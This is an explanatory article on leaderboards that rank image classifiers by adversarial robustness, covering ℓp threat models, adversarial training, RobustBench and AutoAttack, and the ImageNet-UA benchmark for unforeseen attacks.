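# Leaderboards for robustness across multiple and unforeseen threat models

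## What a robustness leaderboard measures

A robustness leaderboard is a public table that ranks machine-learning models by how often they still give the right answer after someone has altered the input to cause a mistake. The best-known tables rank image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Most of the test pictures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a collection of larger labelled photographs in a thousand classes.

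### Adversarial examples and threat models

Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. In a famous case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) shifted the values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. A person sees no difference, but the classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture with both labels.

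The direction of each shift came from a single calculation. A model's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets more wrong, and the gradient of the loss shows, for each value in the image, whether raising that value makes the answer worse. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. They explain that such small steps work because the steps add up. If a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight of average size m and sums the results, shifting each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (three colours per pixel), so the sum can change a lot even when no single value changes noticeably.

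A robustness test needs a rule about what the attacker may do, because an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct label. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence come with a threat model covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one there is often no experiment that could prove the defence wrong. Leaderboards for image classifiers usually count any wrong label as a success and assume the attacker knows the model completely (the white-box setting). This leaves capabilities to be specified, so in this field "threat model" mostly means what an attacker may do to an input. It specifies an attack type, which is a family of changes such as small pixel noise or colour shifts, and an attack strength, written ε, which limits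 the size of the change within that family.

### Three measures of a small change

Most threat models cap the size of the attacker's change with an ℓp norm. Suppose an attacker alters a greyscale image of four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, by changing the first pixel by +0.03 and the second by −0.04 and leaving the others alone.

- The ℓ1 norm is the total change: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
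- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value: 0.04.

If the attacker instead changes all four pixels by 0.04, the ℓ∞ norm stays at 0.04, but the ℓ2 norm rises to 0.08 and the ℓ1 norm to 0.16. Faint noise across the whole image can therefore satisfy an ℓ∞ cap but exceed an ℓ1 cap, which allows big changes to a few pixels.

The gap widens on a full image. Two common caps for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 cap. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 cap but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ cap. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, even though these are the two most similar attack types discussed below. They are also still the two most studied, according to *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026).

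### Training against an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change the threat model permits. Since the attacker can leave an image unchanged, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training: attack the model while it learns, and train it on the attacked images with their original labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one optimisation problem with two layers:

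min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations δ, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the δ in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ to reduce this worst-case loss. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes δ by a small step in the direction that increases the loss and moves it back into S if it has left. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack in their tests.

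Robust training lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, finds that this gap is smaller for the newest robust models than for early ones, but still substantial. The training also gives no guarantee about perturbations outside the set S, because the worst-case loss covers only those inside it.

### Changes that an ℓp cap describes badly

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes nearly every pixel value, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is large, yet the picture looks the same. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) starts from this observation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives the opposite example of blurring, which changes an image obviously to the eye but only slightly in ℓ2. Norms can therefore overstate or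 understate how different an image looks, and researchers have built several attack types that exploit this mismatch.

StAdv, an attack by Xiao and colleagues, moves pixels instead of changing their colours as earlier attacks did. The attacker assigns each pixel a small displacement and searches for displacements that fool the model, with a penalty when neighbouring pixels move differently. The attack succeeded on about 99% of images against two undefended CIFAR-10 networks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar attack called Elastic, which caps the displacements directly and smooths them with a Gaussian filter. The resulting image looks as if seen through slightly uneven glass.

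The ReColor attack in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) applies one function to the colour of every pixel, so all reds might turn light red together. The function can change each colour only by a limited amount and must change similar colours in similar ways. Because this preserves edges and shading, a whole image can darken quite a bit before anyone notices, whereas independent changes of that size to separate pixels would look like noise. The attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.0%.

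JPEG stores each small block of an image as a sum of wave patterns. The JPEG attack of Kang and colleagues changes the strengths of these waves, within an ordinary norm bound, and then decodes the result back into pixels. A small change to one wave appears as a ripple across its whole block.

The last type limits how different the edited image looks, instead of listing permitted edits. It relies on LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance from Zhang and colleagues that compares a trained neural network's internal activations on the two images. On a collection of 484,000 human judgements, distances of this kind matched people far better than older formulas did. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) lets the attacker make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance small. This attack succeeded on nearly every image where the paper's ℓ2 or StAdv attacks did.

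The same paper shows that protection against one attack type carries over little to others. Laidlaw and colleagues trained copies of one network on CIFAR-10, each against a single attack type, and tested every copy against four. The figures are the percentages of test images that the model still classified correctly. The last column is union accuracy, the percentage of images classified correctly under all four attacks.

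| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| ReColor | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

Training against ℓ∞ noise helps a great deal against colour shifts but hardly at all against displaced pixels. The ℓ∞-trained model's union accuracy (1.0%) is lower than its lowest accuracy against any single attack (4.8%) because different images fall to different attacks. A common defence of ℓp testing, made by Carlini and colleagues, is that a model without ℓp robustness will almost certainly fail in realistic settings too, though they concede that ℓp robustness does not imply robustness in those settings. This is plausible when the attacker can add pixel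 noise among other things, but it does not hold for each attack type separately. The StAdv row shows that the StAdv-trained model has essentially no robustness to ℓ∞ noise, yet it still classifies more than half the images correctly under StAdv.

### Why the measured number is an upper bound

Every figure in that table could be too high. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain, computing exact robust accuracy under an ℓp cap is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice means hopeless for large ones. Evaluators run an attack instead and count the images it fails to break. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image. An unsuccessful one proves nothing, since a better search might have found a way through. If one attack breaks 40 images out of 100, robust accuracy is at most 60%; if a second attack breaks ten others,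 it is at most 50%. More attacks can only push the number down. (Certification methods give a lower bound by mathematical proof, but often one far below the true value.)

Accuracy measured against weak attacks can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-tested published defences with stronger attacks. Accuracy fell from 75% to under 10% for one CIFAR-10 defence, and from 75% to 0% for one ImageNet defence. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 barely moved from its original 47%, so a table built on the original attacks would have wrongly ranked it below the first defence.

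Gradient masking is the usual reason a defence looks more robust than it is. Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence that flattens or scrambles it can stop them from finding adversarial examples that still exist. Carlini and colleagues therefore hold that a defence should be judged by an adaptive attack, which is designed against that particular defence after studying how it works. Adaptive attacks take skilled labour and differ from one defence to the next, so they are poorly suited to a leaderboard. The common compromise is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. However, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack provides no way to check how close it got to the worst case, so a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. In a ranking over many attack types, this uncertainty applies separately to each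 type.

### What the defender knew

A score also depends on whether the defender prepared for the attacks in the test. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this with two sets of attacks. K contains those that can occur at test time, and the knowledge set contains those that the defender may use information about when building the model.

A defender has full knowledge when it trains against the same set of attacks it later faces, such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. It has partial knowledge when the two sets differ but overlap, as when a model trained only on ℓ∞ noise faces ℓ∞ noise, StAdv and ReColor. It has no knowledge when the sets share nothing, as when a model trained on invisible ℓp noise faces a visible patch pasted over part of the picture. Dai and colleagues regard partial knowledge as the realistic case for image classification, since attackers can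 use known attacks as well as new ones. The strength of an attack matters as much as its type. A defender that trained on ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.50 and faces 0.51 has a mild mismatch.

Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one unknown to the designer of the defence. For example, online advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to evade blockers trained on earlier ads. On a public leaderboard, anyone can read the list of test attacks, so "unforeseen" can only mean that an attack was not used in building the model. StAdv, which Xiao and colleagues published in January 2018, still counts as unforeseen for a model built years later with ℓ∞ training alone. A good score on such attacks is therefore only indirect evidence of robustness to attacks nobody has invented yet.

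### What a shared table adds

Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples by 2020. Papers on defences already contain results tables, but each research team chooses which attacks to test its own defence against, how strong to make them, and how much effort to put into breaking it. Dai and colleagues found the same problem in research on multiple attacks, where each group tested on its own small selection.

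A leaderboard tests every entry with the same attacks. Its maintainers can set rules for admission, such as barring models whose construction makes standard attacks fail without making the model safer, and can run the tests themselves instead of copying figures from papers. A leaderboard can also stay open, so an outsider who finds a stronger attack on an entry can get its score lowered years later, whereas contests at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 recorded the best defences as of a deadline. But someone has to keep running the tests. An earlier site, RobustML, collected claims and relied on volunteers to check them, and Croce and colleagues report that the checks came too rarely to keep it current.

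The table also ranks the models publicly, and with several attack types the ranking depends on how the scores are combined into one number. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two further models against all four attack types at once, one on the average loss and the other on the largest loss. The first has the higher mean accuracy over the four attacks, about 41% to 40%, but the second has the higher union accuracy, 21.4% to 14.7%. Dai and colleagues object to both measures because one very hard attack can lower every model's score regardless of merit. Their own score, the competitiveness ratio, divides a model's accuracy on each attack by the accuracy of a model trained specifically against that attack.

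## RobustBench: one threat model at a time

Each RobustBench table covers a single threat model, so the maintainers do not have to combine scores across attack types. The site grew out of a table that Croce and Hein (2020) kept on the code page for *AutoAttack*, and it opened in October 2020.

### The separate tables

Four tables rank models under deliberate attack. The counts and averages below come from *VanillaBench* (July 2026). CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

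| Test images | Limit on the change | Models | Mean robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7 |

Scores from different tables are not comparable. A robust accuracy of 60% is above average in the ℓ∞ table for CIFAR-10 and far below average in the ℓ2 table, though both tables use the same photographs. Croce and colleagues took each ε from earlier researchers, who aimed for changes too small to alter the correct label.

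ImageNet's 50,000 test images are too many for attacks that need a lot of computation, so the maintainers drew 5,000 at random and use the same ones for every model. Models also resize the images differently before classifying them. The maintainers treat this as a design choice, like the choice of network, and apply the same ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 to every entry. This works because ℓ∞ limits each value separately, whereas a fixed ℓ2 limit would allow less change per pixel in larger images.

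Other tables cover common corruptions such as fog and random noise, which are applied without searching for the change that does the most damage to each image. The score is the average accuracy over 15 corruption types at five levels of severity, and the resulting order is quite different. In RobustBench's corruption table for CIFAR-10, the network that held the ℓ∞ record in 2021 ranks 18th with 82.82%. The top two networks each score 92.78%, and an ordinary undefended network scores 73.46%. The average also hides large differences between corruptions. When Croce and colleagues tested the heaviest fog on 1,000 images, the ordinary network got 74.4% right and three ℓ∞-trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8%.

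Croce and colleagues kept the tables separate so that each model would be tested under the threat model it was trained for. They list the failure to do this among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark. This approach is fair to a model's makers, who may have claimed nothing about other attacks, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against them. The maintainers named two possible additions, a table for several ℓp norms at once and one for perturbations unseen in training. Neither was among the tables that *VanillaBench* found in 2026, although Croce and Hein had released an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack in March 2021. Other groups have since re-tested RobustBench entries on further attacks and shown that ranks can change with ε or the norm.

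### AutoAttack's four attacks

RobustBench evaluates every entry in the four attack tables with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are improved versions of PGD.

Ordinary PGD moves the image by a fixed step each time, and the result depends heavily on the step size. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size automatically. It starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points during a run of 100 steps. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the image with the highest loss. This lets it explore the permitted set with large steps before refining the attack with smaller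 ones.

AutoAttack's first component is APGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. An attack using this loss can fail when the gaps between the model's scores are large. Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for deer, which convert to a probability of about 0.87 for cat. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but it brings the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow.

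The second component therefore runs APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and the multiplication doesn't change it. The loss becomes positive when the model makes a mistake. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time and tries nine of them, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

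FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that pushes the image into another class, and succeeds if that change is within ε. It follows the gradients of the scores themselves and often works on models with masked gradients. AutoAttack ends with *Square Attack*, for cases where gradients don't help. This attack alters square patches at random positions and keeps the alterations that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It needs only the model's scores and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image.

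The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. The table below shows why Croce and Hein wanted four attacks. It gives the robust accuracy (in percent) of four CIFAR-10 models under each attack, at 8/255 or very close to it. Each model is named after a shortened title of the paper that introduced it.

| Model | Paper's own figure | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
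|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled Data | 62.5 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| Sensible Adversarial Learning | 57.2 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 35.4 | 61.3 | 34.2 |
| Neural Level Sets | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The cross-entropy attack barely lowered the accuracy of Neural Level Sets, which is 81.3% on clean images. Croce and Hein traced this to vanishing gradients, and dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. Against k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them.

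AutoAttack is slow but repeatable. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours to run it on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network using one GPU. Repeating the test with other random seeds changed the result by only about 0.02 points.

### Conditions of entry

A fixed set of attacks gives a fair comparison only if it works reasonably well on every entry. Croce and colleagues therefore accept only models that meet three conditions. They chose these conditions after seeing the same few obstacles to standard attacks in many broken defences.

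The model's output must have useful gradients with respect to the image. This excludes defences such as thermometer encoding, which rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero, and three of AutoAttack's four attacks need a nonzero gradient to work. Attackers can get around the rounding, but the method has to suit the particular defence. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

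The model must also give the same answer every time it sees the same image. ME-Net, for example, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. This randomness makes each gradient noisy. It also makes robust accuracy ambiguous, since the model may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Attackers usually reduce the noise by averaging the gradient over many runs. When Croce and Hein did this with 20 gradient calculations per step, the robust accuracy of ME-Net's best version fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. But averaging is not always enough, so RobustBench excludes random defences.

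Finally, the model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the picture most like the input that an image generator can produce, and classifies that instead. An attacker would have to calculate gradients through the entire search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. Testing such defences usually requires writing losses by hand for each one.

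Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions could discourage research on the excluded kinds of defence. The maintainers preferred a narrower table with reliable figures, and they promise to relax the conditions if someone finds a standard test for the excluded models. Models with mathematical guarantees may enter if they meet the conditions. One such entry has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.4 points apart. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

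### How an entry gets in, and how its score can fall

Researchers submit a model by filling in a form on the project's GitHub page. They need a public paper that describes the method, and they must send the trained model to the maintainers, though they need not publish it. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model based on the researchers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark such entries as unverified and can remove them if they never receive the model.

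A fixed test encourages defences that stop only the four attacks in AutoAttack. RobustBench therefore gives each entry two scores, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has produced. It ranks entries by their best known accuracy, and anyone can propose a stronger attack.

AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. Square Attack is a random search and should not beat attacks that follow the gradient, so when it does, the gradients are probably misleading. The k-Winners-Take-All model prompted this rule. Square Attack had improved on the other attacks by more than ten points, so Croce and colleagues ran it with 30 random starts instead of one, which lowered the model's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

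The warning does not catch every overestimate. MeanSparse, published in June 2024, takes an existing robust network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. Its best version scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the highest figure in that column of RobustBench, with no warning. A later test used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which runs the operation as usual but replaces it with a smooth substitute when calculating gradients. This lowered the score to 73.10%, just below the original network's 73.71%. The same happened to a second MeanSparse entry on CIFAR-10 and to one in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table. *VanillaBench*, which ranks models by the AutoAttack column, still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

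An entry from 2021 lost more accuracy. It added a block based on a differential equation to an existing robust network, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. Images made by attacking the original network reduced the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, again below the original's 66.56%. Without the correction, the entry would have led the table until 2024.

AutoAttack's figures have been much more accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks. A longer chain of attacks in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) lowered the scores of three high-ranking CIFAR-10 models by only 0.10 to 0.16 points. The large corrections have been to models with an unusual component, so AutoAttack scores alone deserve some suspicion for such models.

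### The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ record

The highest best known accuracy in the ℓ∞ table has risen from 44.04% to 73.71%. The main steps below are dated by the papers' publication. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, 70 is the number of layers and 16 is how many times wider they are than in a basic network.

| Date | Paper | Robust accuracy (%) | Network | Added training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* | 44.04 | WideResNet-34-10 | none |
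| 2019 | *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* | 59.53 | WideResNet-28-10 | real |
| October 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* | 65.87 | WideResNet-70-16 | real |
| March 2021 | *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | 66.56 | WideResNet-70-16 | real |
| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | 70.69 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
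| 2023 | *Robust Principles* | 71.07 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | 73.71 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

Almost three-quarters of the rise came by October 2020, and *VanillaBench* found no entry newer than 2024. All the record holders use some form of adversarial training, so the gains come mostly from more data and larger networks. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best models are often very large and come from industrial labs with big computing budgets.

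Comparing entries that share a network or a dataset gives a rough idea of what each factor contributes. In the October 2020 paper, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.87% with additional photographs and 57.14% without them. Later researchers instead generated new images with models trained on CIFAR-10's own training images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million of these to train networks of three sizes. The smallest, an 18-layer network, reached 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38%, and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%. Image quality seems to matter too. In 2023, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.31% with only 20 million images from a better generator, though other training details may have helped.

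In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) derived the first scaling laws for adversarial training, formulas that predict robustness from model size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. The formulas showed where earlier work had used computing power inefficiently. One of the resulting models holds the current record, about three points above the previous best.

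The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because the attack changed some images so that they no longer matched their original labels. If that small test is right, a change of 8/255 sometimes alters the correct answer, so no model can or should reach 100% in this table.

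### The objection that the attacks are easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, also consider 8/255 too strong, but for a different reason: a simple program can tell that someone has tampered with the image. They attacked an undefended WideResNet-28-10 with AutoAttack and five other methods, and trained a detector to separate attacked images from clean ones. The detector uses a Fourier transform to measure how much of the image consists of coarse and fine patterns, and a standard classifier then makes the decision. Lorenz and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and also escaped detection:

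success under defence = share of images that fool the network × share of those that the detector misses

AutoAttack fooled the network on every CIFAR-10 image, but the better of two detectors that used only the images caught all of them, so AutoAttack's success rate under defence was 0%. Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, reached 53% and 43%. Both minimise the change needed to fool the network, whereas AutoAttack's APGD only increases the loss and gains nothing by keeping the change well below the limit, ε. Lowering ε did not make AutoAttack competitive. Detection was easier on larger images. On ImageNet, AutoAttack's success rate under defence fell from 11% at 32 by 32 pixels to 4% at 64 by 64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 rankings may be a poor guide to practical systems, and that such a strong test could hold back methods that would be useful in practice.

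The main reply is that a detector is itself a defence and must be tested against an adaptive attack. In RobustBench's white-box setting, the attacker would know both the detector and the classifier and would look for an image that fools both. Lorenz and colleagues did not try this, and Croce and Hein note that stronger or adapted attacks have broken most proposed defences. An attacker would not even need to adapt to this detector, since it performed at about chance level against DeepFool, an attack designed years earlier.

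The experiment also used a network with no adversarial training, so it does not show whether the images that fool RobustBench's entries are equally easy to detect. The human test by Bartoldson and colleagues is better evidence that 8/255 is too strong for some images, because it does not rely on a detector. The two sides disagree less about realism than the dispute suggests. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy, because attacks outside the laboratory are usually more complex than small ℓp perturbations and very different from them.

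## ImageNet-UA and CARBEN: two earlier ways to widen the test

Researchers were scoring models on attacks outside the usual norms before RobustBench opened. Kang and colleagues proposed a score for unforeseen attacks in August 2019, and by June 2020 they had built it into ImageNet-UA, which tests a model against several attack types, one at a time. CARBEN, from 2022, applies several kinds of change to the same image, one after another.

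### Keeping the test attacks out of training

The 2020 version of ImageNet-UA has six test attacks. Three are ℓ1 noise, Elastic and JPEG, and the other three draw fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise over the picture. RobustBench's corruption tables also include fog, but that fog is random, while in ImageNet-UA the attacker uses gradients to adjust the pattern. Faint snowflakes adjusted this way fool a model more effectively than heavy random snowfall.

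Kang and colleagues advise against training on any of the six attacks because, as with training on test images, a good score would no longer show that the defence generalises. Defenders may train on anything else, including ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise. In the terms of Dai and colleagues, a defender who follows this rule has no knowledge of the test attacks. However, some of those attacks are more similar than others to what defenders train on, since ℓ1 noise is closely related to the ℓ2 noise that many of them use.

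### Choosing the strengths

A model can look robust to an attack because the attack is weak. An ℓ2-trained network in the 2020 paper seemed to resist the Elastic attack at small strengths but failed at large ones. Kang and colleagues therefore test each attack at six strengths, which they choose using adversarial training.

The weakest allowed strength is the largest ε at which a model trained against the attack is almost as accurate as on clean images. On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, this means an accuracy within three points of 87%. The strongest is the smallest ε that either lowers the trained model's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. Kang and colleagues then double ε repeatedly from the weakest strength to the strongest, and keep the six values at which the trained models' accuracies best match those for ℓ∞ noise.

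For Gabor noise, there are ten candidate strengths from 6.25 to 3,200, of which ImageNet-UA uses six: 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. Across these six, the trained models' accuracy falls from 84.0% to 14.6%, similar to the drop from 84.6% to 12.9% for ℓ∞ noise. The matching worked less well for fog, where accuracy is still 64.7% at the strongest setting.

### The UAR score

The trained models also serve as the yardstick for scoring. For each attack and strength, Kang and colleagues trained copies of one network, ResNet-50, at a range of training strengths and recorded the best accuracy that any copy achieved. These reference models are the deliberate exception to the rule against training on the test attacks. A model's Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) against one attack type is

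UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies over the six strengths) / (sum of the reference accuracies over the same strengths)

This example uses three attack strengths instead of six. For Elastic at ε = 2, 4 and 8, the reference accuracies are 78.1%, 75.6% and 57.0%, which add up to 210.7. Suppose a new model's accuracies are 70%, 45% and 10%, which add up to 125. Its UAR is 100 × 125 / 210.7, or about 59. MultiRobustBench's competitiveness ratio divides at each strength before averaging, which would give about 56 here. The mean UAR over the six attack types is called mUAR.

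Adding the accuracies before dividing keeps the score stable when an attack is very strong. The reference accuracy for JPEG at its highest strength is only 1.1%. A model with 2.2% accuracy would earn a ratio of 200% at that strength alone, but its extra 1.1 points add very little to the UAR, which divides by a total of 356.2. The drawback is that strong attacks have little effect on the score. The four weakest JPEG strengths supply 90% of that total, so a model could match the reference on those four, fail on every image at the other two, and still score 90.

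Publishing the reference accuracies also saved other researchers a lot of computation, because they can calculate a UAR with six test runs and no adversarial training.

### Stronger ℓ∞ training can lower the score

Kang and colleagues trained 48 models, each against one of eight attack types at one strength, and tested them on ImageNet-100. Some of the results appear below, along with those for one model trained on two attacks at once. Training strengths are for pixel values from 0 to 255.

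| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR against ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16, and ℓ2, ε = 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Increasing the ℓ∞ training strength from 4 to 16 raises the UAR against ℓ∞ noise by 17 points but lowers the mUAR by almost five. The ε = 16 model would rank first of these seven on ℓ∞ alone, but it ranks fifth on mUAR. Kang and colleagues conclude that strong ℓ∞ training fits the model to ℓ∞ noise and weakens it against other attacks.

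Training on more attack types helped surprisingly little in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Adding ℓ∞ to ℓ2 training doubled the computation for a gain of 0.2 points, and other pairings reduced robustness. A model trained on ℓ1 noise alone had a UAR of 87 against ℓ1 and 59 against ℓ∞. Adding ℓ∞ noise to its training lowered these figures to 62 and 44, so the model got worse even against ℓ∞, the attack it had been given extra training on.

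Some methods raised the score without adversarial training. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. Neither method reduced clean accuracy, but both scores are still less than half of what ℓ2 training achieved.

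### The 2023 revision

In October 2023 Kang and colleagues published a heavily revised version, with Max Kaufmann as first author. It has 19 attacks, 18 of them new by the paper's count, and uses the full ImageNet. The test consists of eight attacks. JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor remain, and the additions include Wood, which overlays rings like wood grain, and Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons. Defenders may use the other eleven to tune their methods. The earlier advice about training is now a requirement, so a defence that used any of the eight test attacks doesn't qualify.

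The revision also replaces mUAR with UA2, a simpler score that averages a model's accuracies against the eight attacks and uses no reference model. The main score uses one medium strength per attack. Kang and colleagues checked these strengths with a study of whether people could still recognise the images. UA2 and mUAR scores are not comparable. Some of the published results follow, in percent.

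| Model | Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | large-scale, without labels | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
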